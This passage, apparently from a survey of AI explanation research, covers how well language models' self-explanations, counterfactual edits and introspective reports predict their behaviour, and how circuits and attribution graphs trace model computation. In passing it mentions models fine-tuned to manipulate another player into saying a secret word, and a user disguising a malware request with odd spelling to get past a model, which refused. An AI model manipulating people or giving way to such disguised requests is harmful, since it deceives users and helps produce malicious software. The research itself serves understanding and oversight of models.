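A plausible explanation might help a predictor even if it came from a model with no special knowledge of the model being predicted. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. They used the top three models from each family.

| Family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, other model's explanation |
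|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations helped predictors more than another model's explanations did in every family, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. But the other model's explanations still provided between 88% and 95% of the gain, so most of what helped the predictors was not specific to the model they were predicting. The help may have come from general reasoning about the task or from a firmer impression of the first answer.

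The remaining difference can matter in individual cases. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, and Sonnet her low salary for someone of her age and education. A second employee had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that this employee would stay, while Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer for the second employee when given that model's own explanation, and got it wrong when given the other model's.

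Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model's decisions that an outside observer can't get from the model's inputs and outputs. Some of the advantage could come from the private reasoning a model writes before answering. The Gemma 3 models, which don't write such reasoning, had the smallest advantage, though it was still positive. In a post about the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues add that models may have learned facts about themselves during training, which would not require them to observe their own reasoning.

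A still simpler possibility is that the same training that makes a model give salary a lot of weight also makes it more likely to write about salary. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of privileged access in a different test, in which a model trained on data about its own behaviour predicted that behaviour no better than another model trained on the same data.

### Short explanations and long reasoning

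For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues also compared the explanation written for the user with the full reasoning trace behind it. The traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, yet the explanations consistently gave a higher NSG. The prompt asked the models to state the important factors in the explanation but not in the trace, where predictors may have had trouble finding them.

By contrast, explanations improved predictions when Hong and Roth tested three small models on questions about Wikipedia passages. Short explanations written after the answer raised exact matches by 3 to 4 points, and step-by-step reasoning raised them by 18 to 24. In one case, the reasoning stated that the passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The follow-up question was when that office was founded, so the predictor could now tell that the model would decline to answer. Two patients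 in a medical table share no such passage, and the weight the model gives each feature is most of what carries over from one to the other.

### The choice of test questions

An earlier study by Hong and Roth varied the test questions while keeping the explanations the same. The original questions came from StrategyQA, the yes-or-no dataset that Chen and colleagues had used. Besides follow-up questions written freely by language models, the researchers made four controlled kinds of change:

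- They replaced a key term with a synonym or a broader term.
- They replaced a quantity word with a stronger or weaker one, as in "Do all birds fly?" and "Do some birds fly?"
- They reversed an assumption behind the question.
- They added one or two relevant facts.

Two language models then predicted the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Explanations raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. The weaker predictor's largest gain was most often on questions with a replaced term. Questions with changed quantity words were among those where the stronger predictor gained most. On questions with added facts, explanations helped the stronger predictor much less than the weaker one, but it already scored 62.7% without them, compared with 40.5% for the weaker one.

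A score of 40.5% on yes-or-no questions is below chance. Hong and Roth report how often the predictors answered as well as how accurate they were, so the low score probably includes questions the predictor declined to answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from predictors answering more often, which couldn't happen in the test by Mayne and colleagues.

Explanations also helped in different ways in the two studies. In Hong and Roth's study, predictors tended to repeat the model's first answer, and explanations usually made them do this less often. In the other study, predictors expected too many changes, and explanations made them expect fewer. Because the explanations corrected opposite errors, a gain measured on one set of questions and predictors can't be assumed to carry over to another.

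The results for people were much weaker. Across all seven kinds of question, the 28 participants improved from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The gain was largest, at 6 points, where the researchers had added facts to the question. But participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would also call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive explanation that doesn't reveal what determines the model's answer.

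On these questions, a language model's predictions matched the participants' about 60% of the time, while random guesses would match half the time. The NSG figures all come from language models, so they may be a poor guide to how much the same explanations would help a doctor or a loan officer.

### Random variation and the attainable ceiling

Language models can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a single run is not good evidence about whether an explanation is faithful. They add that trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can also change the answer. If a model switches from "yes" to "no" between two similar patients, the cause might be chance or wording rather than any medical feature, and a test that compares the two answers would then wrongly count the switch against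 the explanation.

Mayne and colleagues estimated how much of the prediction error is due to chance. They ran two models many times on every second case and compared the explanations with an oracle that always predicts the model's most common answer, which is the best any predictor can be expected to do. The oracle's NSG was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the explanations reached 35.6% and 34.9%. The explanations therefore achieved 46% of the attainable gain for Qwen and 38% for Gemma.

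These ceilings correspond to accuracies of about 94% and 97%. With explanations, the predictors were wrong on 18.6% of pairs for Qwen3-32B. The oracle would be wrong on about 6.4%, so chance accounts for about a third of these errors. By the same calculation, it accounts for about a seventh for Gemma 3 27B.

So random variation can't explain most of the shortfall, but it does make misleading explanations harder to count. For Qwen3-32B, all five predictors were wrong on 7.4% of pairs, only slightly more than the oracle's 6.4%, so many of those explanations could have accurately described what the model usually does. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures are 6.2% and 2.6%, so more than half of its misleading cases must have another cause.

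The estimate accounts less well for sensitivity to wording. The oracle has, in effect, a table of the model's usual answer to every question, so it can predict the change even when removing a comma reliably alters an answer. No 135-word explanation could contain all such quirks, so the best short explanation must score below the oracle's ceiling, and nobody has measured how far below. Mayne and colleagues did try three wordings of the prompt on three datasets, and NSG stayed between 26% and 30%. This is evidence that the average is stable, though individual answers may still have changed.

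Their test also can't give a model credit for correctly reporting that its choice was random. In one dilemma with five deaths on either side, GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked an option arbitrarily. Checking that explanation would require running the model repeatedly and comparing how often it chose each option, which the researchers suggest as an extension.

### Newer models and open-ended behaviour

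Karvonen and colleagues used repeated runs to test edited prompts, comparing how often an unexpected behaviour occurred in 30 responses before and after each edit. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved by at most 15. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

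They then tested whether a model's own explanation helped other models predict the effect of such edits. The explanations came from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, which is newer and far larger than any Qwen model in the earlier study. The five predictors ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. When the explaining models had no special training, the predictors did no better with their explanations than with the conversation alone. *Self-CTRL* (2026) likewise reports an NSG of −0.09 for a model without special training in a test about which requests it would refuse.

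Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference from the positive results may come from the tasks. In a table, every case has the same short list of features, so an explanation that names the two or three most important ones gives the reader most of what they need. A long conversation has no such list. The cause of an answer may be a parameter name or a single phrase, and an explanation that misses it doesn't help the reader predict what happens when it changes. The researchers also selected surprising behaviour, which is probably harder to explain than a typical answer.

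One of their examples uses the reasoning a model produced before answering, rather than an explanation it gave afterwards. They asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, citing the show's popularity in its reasoning. When they moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only four of 30 responses.

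## Asking a model for a general rule or for a single changed input

Qwen3-8B could have explained its choice of *Phineas and Ferb* with a general rule that covers every list, such as "I tend to pick shows near the top of a list." It could also have described the effect of a single changed input, such as "If this show had been at the bottom, I would probably have picked another." Both explanations are easier to test than a remark about the show's popularity, because it is clear which inputs they cover.

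### Training in a habit and asking about it

To score a general rule, researchers need to know how the model behaves across many inputs. Some have therefore trained a known habit into a model and then asked the model to describe it. Betley and colleagues (2025) did this with broad tendencies, such as seeking or avoiding risk. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), their training data contained examples of the behaviour but no description of it, and the models could still report their new tendencies with significant accuracy.

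Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with open models. They trained Gemma 2 9B to prefer gambles to smaller but certain rewards, then asked it questions such as whether it prefers risk or safety. All of its answers matched its training. For a model trained to write insecure code, 82% to 85% of answers matched, and for models trained to manipulate another player into saying a secret word, 56% to 72% did.

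"Risk-seeking" is a short explanation that covers every gamble, but it doesn't tell a reader whether the model would choose a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $40 or a guaranteed $60. Researchers also disagree about where such descriptions come from. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the risk result as requiring privileged access to the model's internals. Plunkett and colleagues leave open a simpler possibility, that training a model to take risks also makes it more likely to call itself risk-seeking. The description is correct either way, but the simpler mechanism gives less reason to trust what the model says about its other behaviour.

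### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Plunkett and colleagues tested a more exact kind of report. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos. Every option has five attributes, such as size and ceiling height, and the character gives each attribute a random weight w between −100 and +100. With the attribute values a rescaled to a common range, the character picks the option with the higher score:

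score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They had the models make 50 new choices per character and used these to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimates correlated closely with the intended weights (0.84 and 0.87). The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighed each attribute.

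Common sense doesn't help much here, because Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The two fine-tuned models' reports were much more accurate than those the same models gave without fine-tuning, which were almost unrelated to the weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01). A second round of training, on examples of correct reports, improved the fine-tuned models' reports about characters not in those examples.

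The researchers also tested 100 new characters whose preferences the models had not been trained on, so the models had to infer on their own, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in preferences, before report training | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained-in preferences, after report training | 0.74 | 0.75 |
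| Other preferences, before report training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Other preferences, after report training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues give about 0.80 as the highest correlation that anyone has found for people describing their own weights.

These correlations can be roughly converted into fidelity scores. If the differences between two options are equally likely to point in any direction, and the weights average about zero, two sets of weights with correlation r give the same option the higher score with probability 1 − arccos(r)/π. That is about 68% for a correlation of 0.54 and 77% for 0.74, compared with 50% for guessing. A reader with the five reported numbers could therefore predict the model's choice for any pair of condos that Macbeth might see, and would be right roughly two thirds to three quarters of the time.

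The improvement on the other preferences matters more in practice, since nobody needs a model to report preferences that researchers trained into it, but it is harder to interpret. Jean Valjean's tastes are not random, so a model could guess many of the weights from common sense, and the second round of training may have taught it to express such guesses better. The tests also covered only one kind of decision, a choice between two options with listed attributes.

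*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest began to describe its choices accurately. The reports from the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their choices, so reversing those reports would have made them more accurate.

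Atkinson and colleagues then compared two saved copies of a 32-billion-parameter model from one training run. In the earlier copy, the weights behind the model's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. In the later copy, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training had never included reports. A model can therefore follow a rule closely long before it can state it. Where the model stores the preferences may also matter, since training only the first 10 to 20 of the 40 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model made its reports markedly more accurate.

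### Why a trained-in rule is an easy case

The researchers designed the rule in these experiments to be short. Five weights completely describe a character's choices, so an explanation that states those weights can be both broad and faithful. The same is true of a statement of the bank's rule, which is to approve anyone with at least 11 favourable facts out of 21.

Bozoukov and colleagues found that adding one fixed list of numbers to a model's internal state reproduced nearly all the effect of training a habit into it, including the model's descriptions of the habit. The lists for risk-taking and for writing insecure code had almost nothing in common. Adding the list for one habit produced descriptions of the other in only 10% to 22% of responses, which suggests that the model has a separate description for each habit rather than a general ability to describe itself.

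A model's ordinary behaviour comes from training on very varied text and may have no short summary. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the "actual" weights by fitting a five-weight formula to the model's choices, even for preferences they had not trained in. If ceiling height affected the model's choices only for large condos, the formula would miss this, and so would a report that matched the formula perfectly. Their results show that a model can sometimes state a short rule when one exists, but not that it can summarise behaviour with many exceptions, which is where the tradeoff matters.

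*Self-CTRL* studies something closer to ordinary behaviour, because nobody chose the rule in advance. Llama 3.1 8B had to describe in two or three sentences how it handles a category of requests, and the training rewarded descriptions that fitted its responses. To test the descriptions, another model used them to write requests that Llama should refuse and others that it should accept. Before training, Llama refused 36% of the requests that its description implied it would refuse. Afterwards it refused 92%, and it still accepted 99% of those it should accept.

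Without safeguards, the descriptions often became principles such as "be safe", which apply to everything and predict very little. The researchers countered this partly by using a panel of judges with conflicting ethical theories, who tend to disagree about whether a response follows a vague rule. They also needed both requests that the model would refuse and requests that it would answer, because Qwen3-8B refused so rarely that a vague rule could score as well as a precise one.

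They also tried the reverse, changing the model's responses to fit its descriptions. In principle this can also ease the tradeoff, since a model with simpler behaviour needs a shorter explanation. In the test with new requests, though, it raised the 36% only to 62%, because the descriptions stayed vague. The paper also warns that such training may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

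### Predicting one answer at a time

A model can also make a claim about a single input. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they had not yet given, such as whether the next number they wrote in a sequence would be even, or what the second character of their response would be. Training on 30,000 questions of this kind raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%.

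They then checked whether another model could predict a model's behaviour as well as the model itself could. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o reached only 31.8% after training on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama predicted it (49.4% against 36.6%). Each model evidently had information about itself that the other couldn't learn from the examples.

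This comparison matters because a model's self-report can be correct even if it is based only on the input text. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined two studies in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' internal states. Simple classifiers given only the input words did about as well as the models, or better.

Binder and colleagues suggest that their models work out internally what they would answer, then read off the property they were asked about. This would explain why the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when the property concerned a long output, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. It would also explain why they had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5%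 of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. If the models do predict themselves this way, they get an answer without a reason, so good self-prediction doesn't imply that a model can state the rule it follows.

A self-description should also stay correct when a developer updates the model. After Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, the model's predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a similar effect for explanations of how removing a hint would change an answer.

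Binder and colleagues concede that their task has no practical application, because anyone can run the model on the input. Karvonen and colleagues say the same about training a model to predict whether a given edit will change its answer. A claim about one input is more informative if the model itself has to find the input.

### Edits that would change the answer

In a counterfactual self-explanation, a model names a changed input that would have led it to a different answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. A doctor asks what would have to be different, and the model replies that it would have predicted low risk if the blood pressure had been 110.

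The edit is valid if the model does give the new answer when it sees the edited input in a fresh conversation. Over N inputs,

validity = (1/N) × Σ 1[ f(x′) = y′ ]

where x′ is the edited input and y′ is the intended answer. The edit is minimal if no input closer to the original would also get that answer. How far an edit overshoots is its excess distance:

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

Here x* is the nearest input that gets the other answer. The distance d is the change in each feature as a share of that feature's range, averaged over the features, so it runs from 0 to 1.

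Suppose the bank that requires 11 favourable facts out of 21 rejects an applicant who has nine.

| Proposed edit | Valid? | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|
| Make all 12 unfavourable facts favourable | Yes | 0.48 |
| Make two of them favourable | Yes | 0 |
| Make one of them favourable | No | – |

The first edit is safe because it works for every rejected applicant. But anyone who knows which facts the bank favours could have suggested it. An applicant who knows that the bank counts favourable facts learns from the first edit only that the threshold is from 10 to 21. The second edit narrows this to 10 or 11.

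If the bank adds that the second edit is the smallest possible, its explanation becomes much broader, even though it still mentions only one changed input. The bank is now also claiming that none of the 21 applicants who differ from this one in a single fact would get a loan. If the smallest edit changed five facts, the claim would cover the 7,546 applicants who differ in one to four facts.

### Large edits that work and small ones that fail

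Small artificial datasets let Mayne, Kearns and colleagues measure minimality exactly. Each dataset has two to four features and contains every combination of their values, which comes to 1,600 to 1,936 inputs. The researchers ran seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on every input. They then asked each model for an edit that would change its answer and, separately, for the smallest such edit. The table gives averages over the seven models, and excess distance is calculated for valid edits only.

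| Dataset | Validity, any edit | Excess distance, any edit | Validity, smallest edit | Excess distance, smallest edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When the models could choose any edit, they often made extreme ones. To turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet and four floors, 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest edit, the models usually changed too little. The low excess distances in the last column make the models look better than they were, since a small edit tends to work only when the original input is already close to the boundary. No model found a nearest valid input for more than 32% of the inputs in any dataset.

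Neither a boundary that shifts with the question's wording nor an inability to calculate distances explains the models' failures well. When the researchers tried 50 wordings with Llama 3.3 70B on the income data, 91.4% of its failed edits failed under all of them. In a separate test, o3 always picked the closest of four inputs.

The reasoning of one model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, suggests another cause. None of 30 samples included an explicit attempt to predict the model's own answer to an edited input, and the reasoning often described the boundary as if it belonged to another model. Ordinary self-explanations can still help on nearby inputs, as Mayne and colleagues later found, because a model can name the right features without being able to identify the value at which they change its answer.

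Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models on six text datasets. Five of the seven had a validity above 90% on film reviews, but none exceeded 13% on school maths problems. The maths task is stricter because the edited problem must lead to one particular number, while an edited review only has to lead to the other of two labels.

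In one problem, a box holds 2 pounds of jelly beans. Someone adds enough brownies to triple the weight, then 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and finally enough gummy worms to double the total. The answer is 16 pounds. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. Changing the first 2 pounds to 3.5 would have worked, but the model changed it to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. It then gave 26 as its answer to the revised problem.

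### What improved the edits

Larger models are generally better at editing an input so that their own answer changes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models on film reviews and on pairs of sentences where the model judges whether one follows from the other. With a plain prompt, edits to reviews changed the answer 17% of the time for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model and 94% for the largest. The figures for the smallest and largest Llama 3 models were 3% and 82%. Across all settings, each doubling in size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points.

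The gains seem to level off among the largest models. On the sentence pairs, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 95% and the 72B version scored 94%. This may be why Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, who tested no small models, found no clear link between general ability and the quality of the edits.

Changes to the prompt had mixed effects:

- Kalyvas and colleagues kept the original question and answer in the conversation while the model wrote its edit. This gave the highest validity in 12 of 20 settings.
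- They also had models list the words behind an answer and then edit only those. This kept the text closest to the original in 15 of 20 settings, but it beat the plain prompt on validity in only 11 and lowered validity for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks.
- Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tried a similar prompt. It raised one model's validity on maths problems from 0% to over 70%, but cut another's from 90% to 47% on everyday decisions.
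- Mayne, Kearns and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 70B to predict its own answer to each candidate edit. Validity on the house data rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the excess distance grew.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal edits, yet their larger models still had high validity. Film reviews are probably an easier case, since replacing "dull" with "engaging" clearly changes the verdict, while a table doesn't show the floor area at which a model's answer changes. The edits were also not obviously small. With the plain prompt, the largest Qwen model's edits averaged 22% of the review's length, and Kalyvas and colleagues don't claim that these were the smallest edits that would work.

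When Dehghanighobadi and colleagues left the request for an edit in the conversation while the model answered the edited problem, Gemma 2 27B's validity on maths rose from 6% to 85%. This apparent improvement comes from a flaw in the test, because the edits were the same but the model could see which number it was supposed to produce. A user who checks an edit in the same chat can get a similarly misleading result.

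### Which claim is easier to check, and which is more useful

The validity of an edit is much easier to check than a general rule. Apart from random variation, one run of the model in a fresh conversation is enough, while a general rule, like an anchor, takes many runs. An edit's minimality is also hard to check, because it requires running the model on every closer input, and nobody can list all of those for ordinary text.

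But anyone who can run the model to check an edit can also search for a better one. If the predicted risk changes only once between blood pressures of 135 and 110, repeatedly testing the midpoint finds the change to within one unit in five runs, without any explanation from the model. Someone who can't run the model has to trust the edit, and on the datasets of Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, an edit that the model offered as the smallest was usually wrong.

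A general rule is more useful to most readers because it covers cases that nobody has tried and, if it is accurate enough, lets them work out edits for themselves. Suppose a model choosing for Macbeth scores one condo 10 points above another and gives size a weight of 50. The second condo wins if its size grows by more than 20% of the full range. If the model's reported weight is 80, the reader will wrongly expect 12.5% to be enough. Reports as accurate as those Plunkett and colleagues obtained after training can show an auditor roughly which attributes matter and in which direction. For an applicant with a close decision, running the model on a few edited applications is more reliable than asking it for a rule or an edit.

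## Circuits and readable models: explanations of the computation itself

Running a model on edited applications shows what it decides but not how. The three banks' programs, for example, apply the same lending policy in different ways, and only someone who reads the code can tell them apart. Some researchers try to read neural networks in a similar way by tracing the computation inside an existing network, and others build models designed to be readable.

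TREPAN's tree imitates a network from outside, and a self-explanation is the model's report about itself. An explanation made of the model's actual parts seems much harder to get wrong than either, but it can still leave parts out, and different parts may matter for different inputs.

### How researchers find and test a circuit

A circuit is a set of a network's parts and connections that together produce some behaviour. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the parts are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each position.

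Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a standard example. A language model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". To find the parts responsible, researchers use activation patching, which Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe as three runs of the model:

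1. Run the model on the original sentence and record what every part outputs.
2. Run it on a changed sentence without the relevant information, for example one in which Mary gives the apple.
3. Repeat one of these runs, but overwrite one part's output with its value from the other run.

If copying a part's value from the changed run into the original run makes "Mary" less likely, the model needed that part. If copying the original value into the changed run brings "Mary" back, that part is enough to restore the answer. Automated methods score every connection in roughly this way, average the scores over many examples, and keep the smallest set of top-scoring connections that preserves most of the behaviour, usually at least 80%.

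Circuit researchers call their main score "faithfulness", though it is closer to what earlier sections called fidelity:

score = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(G) − m(∅) )

Here m is how strongly the model's output favors the right name over the wrong one. G is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit overwritten, and ∅ is the model with the circuit overwritten too. If m is 3 for G, 2 for C and −1 for ∅, the score is 3/4, or 75%.

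A high score shows that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but the rest of the network might produce it just as well. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore adds a test that overwrites the circuit and leaves everything else alone. This test can mislead too, because a large drop may only mean that the circuit includes parts that many tasks need. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), changing the overwriting method can also reverse the ranking of the methods that find circuits.

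### Anthropic's attribution graphs

A whole attention head or MLP block usually does many unrelated jobs, so knowing that one is involved explains little. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for smaller pieces. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a language model's MLP blocks from millions of "features". Only a hundred or so features are active at any position in the text, and many respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital". Replacing the MLP blocks with these features gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads.

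The largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. Its most likely next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the researchers kept only those where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. Random guessing among thousands of tokens would almost never match, so 50% is substantial, but it is still far too low for the replacement model to serve as a general account of the original.

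Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local version for each prompt. For each MLP block, they subtract the features' reconstruction from the block's true output and add the difference back as a fixed error term. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine where each head reads from, at their values in the original model. The local version then exactly matches the original model's output on that prompt. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. LIME's formula is local in the same sense, although LIME samples altered inputs and this method works on the network's internals.

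An attribution graph shows the active features in this local version and how strongly each affects the others. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and then to the answer. To check such paths, the researchers reversed the sign of some features in the original model and tested whether later features weakened as the graph implied.

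They did the same with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, on the sum 36 + 59. One path in the graph computes the last digit, and others estimate the approximate size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the approximate size but added 9 to 9. When they suppressed the features for the 9 in 59, it answered 91, but the same reasoning would predict 92.

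The perfect match on each prompt depends on the error terms. They affect other nodes in the graph, but their own causes are unexplained. In one test, a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

Fixing the attention patterns also leaves part of the computation unexplained. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to features on the correct option. It didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

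The graph for even one short prompt can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune it. The table shows the effect of pruning for one acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from error terms and deleted nodes.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
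| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph with 27 nodes leaves out over 40% of this input and still covers only one prompt.

### From one prompt to many

The replacement model also has weights between features that are the same for every prompt and could in principle provide a general map of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues found most of these weights hard to interpret. Millions of features share the same channels, so two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them that has no effect. The map became much clearer when they kept only the features active on two-digit addition, a domain with 10,000 possible prompts.

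The features become narrower as the reconstruction improves. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders reproduced the model's activity better, but their individual features tended to cover fewer of the prompts. To get a readable graph, the researchers group related features by hand, which they say probably loses information.

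Attribution graphs date from 2025, but the problem remains. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still lists incompleteness, scalability and generalisability among the field's open problems.

### Does one circuit cover a whole task?

Other researchers look for a circuit that explains a whole task. Rai and colleagues tested how broadly such circuits apply. They wrote several variants of each of four tasks, for example with three people in the sentence about the apple instead of two, then found a circuit for each variant and tried it on the others. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants. In only 43 pairs did each circuit work on the other's variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in seven neither did.

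In one task, a model reads a list of objects in boxes and has to recall what a certain box contains. Researchers used questions about the first object to find a circuit in Qwen 2.5 7B. The circuit scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Circuits generally transferred less well between positions that were further apart, much as Qwen3-32B's self-explanations helped less when more features of a case changed.

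Searching for a circuit on more varied examples doesn't necessarily solve this. Rai and colleagues mixed the box questions with addition problems in equal numbers and looked for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Circuit found from | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the specialised one. But 98% of its connections also appeared in one or both of the specialised circuits, so it probably combined two separate mechanisms. A high score on varied inputs is therefore weak evidence that the model handles them all in the same way. These circuits are also very large. Each contains 5% of the model's connections, which for Llama is about 50,000 out of a million, and the parts they connect need explaining too.

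Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by which connections matter for them and finding a circuit for each group. This worked best for the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit transferred. Elsewhere, the groups were often no more informative than random ones. Like BETA's set of rules, the result is a collection of narrower explanations, and someone still has to work out which inputs each one covers.

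Bayat Makou and colleagues give a reason for more optimism. They studied a copying task in which a sequence such as A B C D appears once, A B C appears again, and the model should continue with D. They grouped the copied tokens by how common they were and found 75 circuits in five small models. The circuits looked different for common and rare tokens, but connections that appeared only in the circuits for one group also worked on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search had apparently picked different circuits from many that work equally well.

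Copying was also the task on which Rai and colleagues found no failures, with all nine pairs transferring in both directions. Some behaviours therefore seem to have a circuit that holds across many inputs, but recalling the contents of a box does not seem to, at least in the models they tested. As with the bank that counts favourable facts, an explanation can be broad with little loss of faithfulness when the model does the same thing every time.

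Even then, a circuit can look shorter than it is. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of a selected part, including connections that the search rejected. The rejected connections contribute to the circuit's measured accuracy but don't appear in the explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping them could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

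After finding an important part of a network, researchers often simplify it before explaining what it does. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such simplifications stay accurate on new kinds of input in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers to close brackets in strings like "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. An attention head finds the matching bracket by comparing the lists of numbers that represent the brackets. The researchers compressed these lists, keeping only the few directions along which they varied most.

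The simplified model, with only four directions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On patterns not seen in training, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. A different simplification, which made the head read only from its top-ranked bracket, matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting. Someone who studied only the simplified models would underestimate the original in the first case and overestimate it in the second.

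The problem also appeared in larger models that Friedman and colleagues trained to complete Java code. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the models' predictions changed more often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a head that seems to help the model repeat names from earlier in the code. After they simplified it, the model made the same predictions for repeated names as the original 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on the other languages.

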